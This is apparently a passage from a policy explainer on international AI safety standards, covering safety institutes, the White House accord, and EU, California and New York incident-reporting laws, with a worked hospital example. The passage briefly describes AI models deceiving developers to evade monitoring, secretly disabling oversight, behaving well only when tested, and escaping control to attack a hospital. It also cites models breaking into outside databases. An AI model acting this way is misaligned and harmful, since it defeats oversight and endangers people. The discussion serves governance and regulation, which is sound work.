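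At the Dialogue itself, Costa Rica proposed a smaller step, which was for countries to work on shared terminology and comparable classes of risk before the next session, according to a United Nations transcript. That session is in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027 (United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*). By then a new secretary-general will have replaced Guterres. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) notes that the new secretary-general can't abolish the Dialogue alone, because the General Assembly created it, but that the Dialogue could become a lower priority.

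### Safety institutes and standards bodies

Leaders at the Seoul summit in May 2024 agreed to link their AI safety institutes in a network. The UK government said members would share information about models' capabilities and risks and monitor safety incidents. When the network first met that November, its ten members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the United States. China was not a member. The network has since dropped "safety" from its name and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

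The network's joint tests address the problem of competent teams reaching different verdicts on the same model. In the first exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes led tests of Meta's Llama 3.1 on general knowledge, made-up answers and performance in several languages. They found that small differences in method could affect the results. Tests of whether a model helps people make biological weapons are probably even more sensitive to method, because testers also have to decide what counts as help.

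The network can't force a developer to hand over a model. The American and British institutes get access through voluntary agreements, which companies could end, whereas the AI Act lets the EU's AI Office demand access to general-purpose models. The Paris signatories hope the network will make test methods and results easier to compare and more accessible to countries in different regions. Southeast Asian governments have also set up a regional safety network led by Malaysia, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026).

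ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), its counterpart for electrical technology, have run a joint committee on AI since 2017. It is one of the few places where American and Chinese experts write AI standards together. The American standards body provides the secretariat, and the committee held its first full meeting in Beijing.

The committee's best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, dates from December 2023. It requires an organisation to manage AI through steps such as assessing risks, assigning responsibilities and carrying out internal audits, all of which an independent certifier can check. But it doesn't set limits that a model must stay within. The certificate Anthropic obtained in January 2025 therefore shows that the company had a system for managing risk, but not whether any particular Anthropic model is safe.

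Standards for medical software are older and more specific to the product. IEC 62304, from 2006, covers how makers develop, test and maintain such software, and regulators in the United States and Europe both rely on it. The maker of the chest-scan reader therefore has a detailed procedure to follow that regulators in several markets already accept, which a frontier developer lacks.

### One government and six companies

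The US government instead dealt directly with developers through the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary commitment that company heads signed in September 2026. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. Minimum standards for companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

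The accord covers more of the important developers than the Paris declaration, because Google and Meta take part. It also has dates, which the Paris declaration lacks. The American government has more influence over these companies than any other government does, since it buys their products and can restrict their exports.

But the accord covers no Chinese developers, and a company that misses the deadline would face embarrassment but no fine. The auditors will work for the companies they audit, so they may hesitate to fail a good customer. The minimum standards could reduce this problem if they specify what an auditor must examine and publish. They could also matter abroad if other governments accept the same audits.

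### Skill, speed and legal force

The institutes have the clearest advantage in **technical skill**. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, told parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights in February 2026 that the country's AI Security Institute had "unparalleled pre-deployment access" to advanced models. No parliamentary committee has anything comparable. According to Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK*, peers at the committee's session referred to an institute report in which nearly all attacks on models' safeguards had succeeded. Legislators could ask the minister about the attacks without running them themselves.

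Heads of government and company executives are best on **speed**. The White House accord gave companies about three months to hire auditors, whereas an ISO standard usually takes about three years and the IPU's assemblies meet twice a year. But leaders have been quick partly because they left out the difficult part, which is finding out which tests of AI work. Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, compared AI safety to the introduction of the A380, a very large passenger aircraft. Researchers had to study the turbulence behind it in different conditions before anyone could set a safe distance for other planes, Digital Watch reports.

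Governments could give standards much more **legal force** than legislators at a meeting can, because governments can negotiate a treaty. They chose not to in September and November. Their voluntary texts may still change what companies do. By February 2026, 25 organisations in nine countries had submitted reports under the G7's code of conduct for AI developers, according to Mathias Cormann, the OECD's secretary-general. The reports don't prove that any model is safer, but legislators' declarations have not led developers to do even that much.

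### Who should decide how much risk is acceptable?

The IPU's main argument for involving legislators is that the public should consent, through its representatives, to the risks it bears. Suppose that at one setting the chest-scan software finds 90 of every 100 tumours and raises 50 false alarms for every 1,000 healthy patients. At a more sensitive setting, it finds 95 tumours but raises 150 false alarms. The second setting would save some lives but send many more healthy people for worrying and sometimes risky examinations. A laboratory can measure both settings precisely, but choosing which one a safety standard should require also means weighing the lives saved against the harm to healthy people.

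A safety test needs a threshold, and if no elected person chooses it, the ISO committee or safety institute that writes the test will. United Nations in Ukraine's *New Global Dialogue Urges to Shape AI Around People, Rights, and Trust* reports that Guterres raised a broader version of this worry when he told the Dialogue that societies were undergoing an experiment "without a plan, and without consent".

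Elected governments already decide how much risk is acceptable when ministers, and regulators who answer to them, set limits for medicines, food additives and radiation. A British prime minister holds office because the House of Commons supports the government, and so has a stronger mandate than a backbencher at an IPU assembly. Few voters know who represents them at the IPU, and some of its member parliaments were not freely elected.

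This reply is convincing as an objection to legislators' meetings, but less so as a defence of the Paris declaration. Medicines regulators work under laws that legislators debated in public, whereas a government can sign a declaration without asking its parliament, and opposition parties have no part in the signing. Nine unelected company chiefs signed alongside the national leaders. Bahrain, which signed both the September and November texts, is a monarchy whose king appoints the government. Neither a summit nor an interparliamentary assembly can provide the best evidence of public consent, which would be a vote at home on a published text that the opposition had a chance to criticise.

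### Why might companies want harmonised rules?

Microsoft and Meta told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that they would welcome more harmonised standards. Ginny Badanes of Microsoft thought the main problem was fragmentation rather than inactivity, and worried that the variety of approaches left the broader safety and human-rights risks unaddressed. She wanted international standards to provide a basic level of agreement. Rob Sherman of Meta said his company does not build separate AI models for different countries.

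Sherman's remark points to the simplest motive, cost. If ten countries each require a different €2 million safety test of the same model, the developer pays €20 million. It would pay only €2 million if all ten accepted one test. The public could gain too, because the developer's specialists would have more time to make that test a good one.

Companies may also support common standards out of self-interest. A common standard could be weaker than the strictest national one, and large companies can afford to send experts to the committees that write it. Companies can also call for global rules to delay national ones. When members asked whether voluntary safeguards were enough, Sherman defended companies' internal reporting but did not call for binding global treaties, according to Computer Weekly.

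Legislators could test these motives by asking each company whether it would support a common rule stricter than the one in its largest market. Microsoft signed the Paris declaration and Meta did not, which is weak evidence that Microsoft is more willing to accept international commitments. Meta accepted the White House's terms, but those may have been harder to refuse.

### How can legislators and the other bodies work together?

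Legislators' organisations mostly present their role as complementary. The Commonwealth Parliamentary Association's *Geneva AI Week reinforces the essential role of Parliaments* describes parliaments as well placed to translate international principles into national law and to scrutinise governments. Many parliaments lack technical expertise, so it makes sense for specialists to design the tests and for legislators to provide money and legal backing and set political limits.

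**Setting a negotiating mandate** comes first, because legislators have the most influence before a text is final. Danish ministers need the backing of a parliamentary committee before they take a position on important EU laws. For trade agreements, the US Congress has set objectives and promised a vote without amendments if the president pursued them. Legislators could have used a similar mandate for AI to tell ministers in Paris to insist on independent testing, which the ministers left largely to companies' discretion.

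**Funding the testing** may do more than giving regulators new powers. Several regulators told the Joint Committee that a lack of resources held them back more than a lack of legal authority. Britain's institute grew out of a taskforce that started with £100 million of public money, far more than Sierra Leone could spend. The leaders who signed the September statement wanted countries in all regions to have access to trusted evaluation, and legislators in richer countries could budget money for this.

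**Turning a standard into law** would fill the largest gap in the Paris declaration. Its signatories promised "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that national authorities have established or recognised. The promise requires nothing in a country whose authorities have done neither. A short statute could name the authority, specify which hazards its tests must cover, let it accept foreign test results and set a penalty. The signatories also promised safe channels for whistleblowers. Ministers may be able to open a reporting line themselves, but protecting an engineer from dismissal will often require changing employment law.

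**Questioning ministers** is the easiest of the four, and legislators can start at once. They could ask which evaluations the government has published in the promised format, where an employee of an AI company can report a danger, and how many serious incidents developers have disclosed. Members in several of the countries that signed could ask the same questions in the same month and compare the answers. They could then check the claims of any minister who blamed a delay on other governments. Coordinating questions like this would probably be a better use of legislators' contacts abroad than another declaration of principles.

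## Which safety standards could countries agree on first?

Countries could probably agree first on rules for AI in health care and for reporting serious AI incidents. Many already have similar laws on medical devices, several jurisdictions now have laws on AI incidents, and neither kind of rule requires armed forces to give up much. Requiring testing before release and setting red lines could prevent far more harm, but governments would find these standards harder to agree on and to check.

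The table gives rough ratings for five candidate standards. Someone who expects an AI catastrophe within a few years should give the last column the most weight.

| Candidate | Military sensitivity | Existing legal overlap | Ease of checking | Harm it could prevent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI in health care | Low | High, through medical-device law | Fairly easy | Frequent errors that each affect one or a few patients |
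| Protection of children | Low | High for sexual abuse images, low for chatbots | Mixed | Serious and widespread, but not catastrophic |
| Incident reporting | Medium | Growing, in the EU and three US states | Moderate, since developers can hide incidents | Repeats of an accident, but not the first one |
| Testing before release | High for cyberattacks and weapons | Partial | Hard | Potentially catastrophic accidents and misuse |
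| Red lines | High | Low for the capabilities of frontier models | Hardest | The gravest harms, if countries obey them |

### AI in health care

Medical-device regulators have worked to align their rules since the early 1990s. Their main forum, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, includes the American, European, Chinese and Japanese regulators. In 2013 they agreed on when software itself counts as a medical device. A year later they agreed on how to sort such software by risk, based on how ill the patient is and how much doctors rely on the result.

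In January 2025 the forum published ten principles for machine learning in medical devices. Under these principles, developers should, for example, keep test data separate from training data and check that both represent the patients who will use the product. The principles are not legally binding, but a regulator can write them into its own requirements.

Regulators in Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States also share audits. An approved auditor visits the maker of the chest-scan software once and checks how it designs, tests and corrects its products. All five regulators can use the auditor's report, but each still decides whether to allow the software.

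Some differences remain after three decades of this work. A manufacturer normally has 30 days to tell the US regulator about a death that its device may have caused, but only 10 days to tell a European one.

UNITE, a network of current and former legislators interested in global health, wants parliaments to build on medical-device law. It wrote a paper with HealthAI, a non-profit that helps countries regulate AI in health. UNITE and HealthAI's *Position Paper for Parliamentarians on Responsible AI in Health* (2025) makes four recommendations:

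- base the rules on principles for responsible AI and on strong laws about health data
- turn the principles into practical checks, such as impact assessments and continuous monitoring
- strengthen existing regulators, and require makers to validate AI tools rigorously
- coordinate across borders, so that useful tools can spread and countries can act together when one fails.

The third comes closest to a safety standard. UNITE and HealthAI also point out that rules on clinical products may miss wellbeing and health-monitoring software, which can also harm people. But they don't propose a minimum accuracy or a timetable, so two parliaments could follow the paper and still enact different tests.

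Poorer countries have the greatest need for shared work. UNITE and HealthAI report that the US regulator had authorised 950 AI-based tools, while African regulators together had approved fewer than ten. An African regulator could save money by accepting American or European approvals, but UNITE and HealthAI warn that AI's performance depends heavily on local conditions.

Suppose the chest-scan software finds 92 of every 100 tumours in the country where its maker trained it, but only 80 in a country where many patients have scars from tuberculosis. Both regulators could use the same test and accept the same audit of the maker, but the second country's regulator would be wrong to accept the first's accuracy figure. A sensible common standard would set the test method and require each country, or group of similar countries, to run the test on local patients.

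### What disease reporting shows

Health law also shows how a reporting duty can fail. Under the International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every country, a government must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of judging that an outbreak may be an international emergency. On 31 December 2019, WHO learned of the first known Covid cluster from public reports, including a notice on the website of Wuhan's health commission. It asked China for information the next day. Chinese officials provided it on 3 January, although the regulations call for at least an initial reply within 24 hours.

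Some governments lack the means to comply. Countries had until June 2012 to build the systems they needed to detect and report outbreaks, and only about one in five said they had met that deadline. The Inter-Parliamentary Union's handbook *Strengthening health security preparedness* (2022) covers what parliaments can do about preparedness. Their most useful power here is probably their control of budgets, because a country can't report much without funding for laboratories.

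Prompt reporting can also hurt the country that reports. When South Africa reported the Omicron variant in November 2021, many countries banned travellers from southern Africa within days. If a government reported an escaped AI agent, foreign customers might likewise abandon its country's companies. Legislators could make governments less afraid to report by agreeing that a prompt report will not by itself be grounds for a ban. They could also copy WHO's power to follow up unofficial reports and ask the government concerned to confirm them.

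### Protecting children

On 19 January 2026 the IPU joined a dozen UN bodies and international organisations in signing a joint statement on AI and the rights of the child. BGIPU (2026), the IPU's British group, describes it as a shared commitment to ground the design, development and deployment of AI in children's rights, safety and well-being. Such a broad commitment is easy to sign, but it doesn't specify what developers should change, so legislators would have to choose a narrower target.

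A ban on AI-generated images of child sexual abuse is the best candidate. The United States has not ratified the UN convention on children's rights, but it and China have both ratified the convention's protocol on sexual exploitation, which requires countries to make it a crime to produce or distribute images of child sexual abuse. Countries' laws still differ on images that show no real child. In 2002 the US Supreme Court struck down part of a ban on computer-generated ones.

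Testing whether a model can produce these images is legally difficult because a tester who gets it to produce one may be committing a crime. In November 2025 the British government proposed letting authorised organisations run such tests. Other countries would need similar exemptions before their testers could apply a common standard.

Chatbots are a harder subject. In December 2025, The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, brought together 76 experts from 16 countries in London. *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* summarises their discussion. Some wanted to prohibit systems that encourage self-harm, and to require an assessment of a product's effects on children's rights before children could use it. But participants recognised that psychological harm is often delayed and varies from child to child, which makes it difficult to prove that a chatbot caused it. Some also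 feared that broad bans would restrict children's freedom of expression.

Legislators could agree quickly on standards for abuse images and leave chatbots until there is better evidence. Waiting is risky because millions of children use chatbots in the meantime. The Future Society reports that several participants thought companies' demands for quantifiable evidence could prevent anyone from ever dealing with these harms.

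### Incident reporting: three laws and one form

Incident reporting is a duty to tell an authority about serious harm or a dangerous failure within a set time. The EU and California already require it of frontier model developers, and New York will from 1 January 2027. Illinois has also enacted such a law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

Under California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a developer must report four kinds of event:

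- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm. The law defines this as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain types.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
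- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

New York copied these definitions in the New York State Legislature's *A. 9449* but chose a much shorter deadline. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report "without undue delay". Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which sets the deadline in days.

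| | EU | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since August 2025 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Triggers | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of laws that protect fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment. The code adds serious security breaches, including theft of weights | The four events above | The same four events |
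| Normal deadline | Under the code, 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for security breaches, 10 for a death and 15 for other harm | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has good reason to believe, that an incident occurred |
| Imminent danger to life | No separate deadline | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police |
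| Who receives the normal report | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |

Now suppose that an American company sells a frontier model in all three places. An agent based on the model escapes the company's control and shuts down the computers of a French hospital, and a patient dies. The company learns this at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027. The hospital soon restores its systems, so the disruption is not irreversible, but the agent is still loose and endangers other patients. The company faces four deadlines:

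| Report | Due by |
|---|---|
| Emergency report under the California and New York laws | Tuesday 2 March, 9 a.m. |
| New York's normal report | Thursday 4 March, 9 a.m. |
| EU report on a death, under the code | Thursday 11 March |
| California's normal report | Tuesday 16 March |

The American states ask for the same four items of information, and the EU's code asks for more. A single form could look like this:

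| Entry on the form | Who asks for it | What the company writes |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the incident | All three | 1 March 2027 |
| Why it qualifies | California and New York | Loss of control that caused a death |
| Short description | All three | An agent left its test environment and disabled a hospital's computers |
| Whether it arose from internal use | California and New York | Yes, the company was using the agent for its own research |
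| Model involved | EU | The model's name and version |
| Harm and people affected | EU | One death, 14 postponed operations |
| Causes | EU | Under investigation |
| Response so far | EU | Revoked the agent's passwords and warned other hospitals |

If the company sent this form to every relevant authority by 9 a.m. on Tuesday, it would meet all four deadlines. It could add the cause later, since both American laws allow amended reports and the European code provides for updates. If the company had already stopped the agent and nobody else was in danger, the strictest deadline would be New York's 72 hours, and a report sent by then would also meet the EU and California deadlines.

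A company can therefore satisfy all three laws by meeting the strictest deadline, but only when an incident triggers all three. If thieves copied a model's weights and nobody was hurt, the European code would require the company to report the theft within five days, but neither American law would normally require a report. If a model secretly disabled its monitoring and hurt nobody, the American laws might require a report that the European rules did not.

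Such gaps matter because many serious warnings don't involve injuries. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes models that found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. If nobody was injured, such a break-in would probably meet none of the four American triggers unless the model had also deceived its developer. Legislators who want a common standard should therefore focus less on the number of hours and more on the list of events. They could start with thefts of model weights, escapes from control and attempts to evade monitoring, whether or not anyone was hurt.

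Countries would also have to agree when the reporting period starts. If a New York developer had good reason to believe on Monday that an incident had occurred but waited until Friday to confirm it, the 72-hour deadline would already have passed.

New York's law shows how a legislature could accept another authority's rules. New York State Legislature's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) lets the state's office designate a federal reporting rule that is at least as strict as its own. A developer that follows the federal rule and sends the state a copy then meets the state's duty too. A legislature could extend this to foreign rules with a short amendment. It could also say explicitly that its regulator may share confidential reports with foreign counterparts, since New York's law mentions only "other governmental entities".

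Some of the systems for reporting and enforcement are ready. California has a portal where developers and the public can file confidential reports, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. New York's attorney general announced an enforcement unit in November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026), and a large developer that fails to report can be penalized up to $1 million for a first violation. In the EU, Forkast reported that only nine of 27 member states had fully designated their AI Act authorities in June 2026. This is less of a problem for frontier models, which the AI Office supervises, than for hospital software.

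California's first annual incident report is due on 1 January 2027, according to the state's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. If the report lists few or no incidents after a year in which models broke into outside systems, legislators will have good reason to think the triggers for reporting are too narrow.

### Costa Rica's proposal and the aviation precedent

At the UN dialogue in July 2026, Costa Rica included incident reporting in what it called "minimal viable interoperability". It also wanted consistent documentation, tests in several languages and, eventually, mutual recognition of tests, audits and certificates. Testing in several languages matters because models often behave less safely in languages with little training data, as the Costa Rican co-chair pointed out in the UN transcript. A company that tests its chatbot only in English may miss failures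 that a Creole speaker would quickly find.

At the same session, an adviser to Japan's government said a comparison of the G7's framework with a Southeast Asian one had found many more similarities than gaps. But a speaker from the software company Infosys had tried to match AI rules in more detail and found it difficult. "Transparency" in an ISO standard meant people could get an explanation of a model's results, whereas in the EU's act it meant the company could produce evidence such as system logs. For incident reports, legislators would have to compare definitions clause by clause.

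Aviation has a much fuller system for investigating accidents. Under rules that date from 1951, the country where an airliner crashes must notify the countries that registered, designed and built it, which may send representatives to the investigation. Investigators aim to prevent future accidents rather than assign blame, and normally circulate a preliminary report within 30 days. Airliners also carry recorders, which usually give investigators evidence to examine.

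A common standard should list the records that AI developers have to preserve, such as an agent's instructions, its actions and the version of the model. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, points out that the American state laws require developers to report incidents but don't specify what evidence they must keep or what investigation follows. In the hospital example, the company could report the incident correctly and delete the agent's logs the next day.

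American pilots can also report their own mistakes in confidence to a programme that NASA has run since 1976. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty. AI engineers could have similar protection for reporting near misses, which they might otherwise keep to themselves.

Aviation accident reporting works less well when an armed force is responsible. After Iran's military shot down a Ukrainian airliner in January 2020, the government denied it for three days. An AI reporting agreement would probably have the same weakness, but reports on civilian accidents would still be useful.

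### Testing before release

Existing rules overlap on which dangers developers should look for. California and New York define catastrophic risk around three: AI that helps with weapons of mass destruction, commits serious crimes or cyberattacks without human supervision, or escapes control. The EU's code also covers weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and adds harmful manipulation. An official Chinese safety framework from 2025 also mentions weapons and loss of control.

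There is no agreement on which assessment result should stop a model's release. California requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments when they deploy a new frontier model, and to state how far outsiders were involved, but each developer defines its own risk thresholds. If a model crossed one, the law would require the developer to follow its own published framework, which might still allow the release.

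Ziosi defends this approach as a response to an "evidence dilemma". Legislators who act too early may entrench rules that don't work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious risks. Trusting companies to design their own safeguards, while giving officials the means to verify the companies' claims, should produce evidence for better laws. The argument is reasonable as long as legislators use that evidence, but it gets weaker each year that they collect reports and still let companies set the thresholds.

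Countries could realistically start with the standard format that the Paris signatories promised for their non-sensitive test results. It could require developers to state which tasks they set, how long the model had, whether its safeguards were on, and who ran the test. A second team could then repeat the test and check whether it got the same result.

The experts in London wanted to go further. The Future Society reports a strong consensus among them for compulsory tests by evaluators independent of the industry. They also discussed a system in which governments set the acceptable level of risk and license private organisations to check models against it. A developer whose model failed could lose its licence to operate.

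### Red lines

The Global Call for AI Red Lines appeared in September 2025, during the UN General Assembly's annual meeting of leaders. More than 200 prominent people signed it, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state. They asked governments to agree internationally, by the end of 2026, on things AI must never do or be used for, and to enforce the agreement robustly. The call left the choice of red lines to governments. Less than a month before the deadline, governments had not reached an agreement.

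Red lines appeal to legislators because they are simple to state. Hardly anyone would argue that AI should help terrorists make a biological weapon. But even a model that explains basic biology helps a little, so an inspector needs to know how much help the standard allows.

One way to measure this is an uplift study, which compares what people can do with and without AI. Suppose testers give 100 novices a harmless task that needs similar skills to making a pathogen. Fifty use only a search engine, and four of them succeed. The other 50 also use the model, and nine succeed. The success rate rises from 8% to 18%, but a difference this large could easily arise by chance in a study this small. Testers would need about 350 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. Even then, somebody would have to decide whether ten extra successes per 100 novices crosses the threshold.

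Other red lines have different problems, which also came up in London. Companies already use AI to help build better AI, so any limit on self-improvement would be somewhat arbitrary. A model may also follow a rule because it detects that it is being tested, then break it later.

Bans on uses are easier to write than bans on capabilities. The EU's AI Act already prohibits certain uses, such as social scoring, in which people suffer unjustified treatment because of how an organisation rated their behaviour. Officials can look for a scoring scheme and fine whoever runs it. A capability is harder to inspect, and people may discover it only after the developer has released the model.

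Some of the experts suggested applying existing treaties on biological, chemical and nuclear weapons to AI, partly through court rulings, because rival countries are unlikely to negotiate new ones. This would save time, and the United States and China have both joined all three. But the biological weapons treaty has no inspectors, so it would provide a ban but no way to check that countries comply.

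### Is it wise to start small?

Supporters of small steps argue that countries learn to trust one another through routine work. Officials who exchange incident reports every month will know whom to call in an emergency, and they will learn from the reports which dangers need stricter rules. The Future Society found broad agreement among its participants that gradual alignment through existing laws and coalitions is more practical than waiting for an ambitious treaty. It also argues that evidence from incidents can help governments define and enforce red lines.

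The agreements to protect the ozone layer are an encouraging precedent. In 1985 governments signed a convention that mainly committed them to do research and exchange information. Two years later they agreed to cut the chemicals that destroy ozone, and in 1990 they agreed to phase out the most important ones.

Critics can reply that small steps take up legislators' attention while the most serious risks go unregulated. Legislators have little time for AI, and a minister who has just signed an agreement on reporting forms can tell them that the problem is being dealt with. Reporting is also a poor defence against an irreversible accident, because the first report would come too late. Critics can also point to climate policy, where governments signed a general convention in 1992 and global emissions were still rising three decades later.

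A few companies make most frontier AI, just as a few made most of the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. But the chemical companies could develop substitutes, and no army needed more of the old chemicals than its rivals had. Agreement on AI may therefore progress more slowly, as it has on climate, unless the first agreement commits countries to a second.

Legislators could build that commitment into an incident-reporting law. For example, each country could require its regulator to propose a compulsory test within six months of any confirmed escape of an AI system from its developer's control, even if nobody was hurt. If no escape occurred, the regulator would have to propose the test by a fixed date. The regulators could share their proposals before any legislature voted. Countries could work on red lines at the same time, because the specialists who design uplift studies are mostly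 different people from those who would agree on a reporting form.
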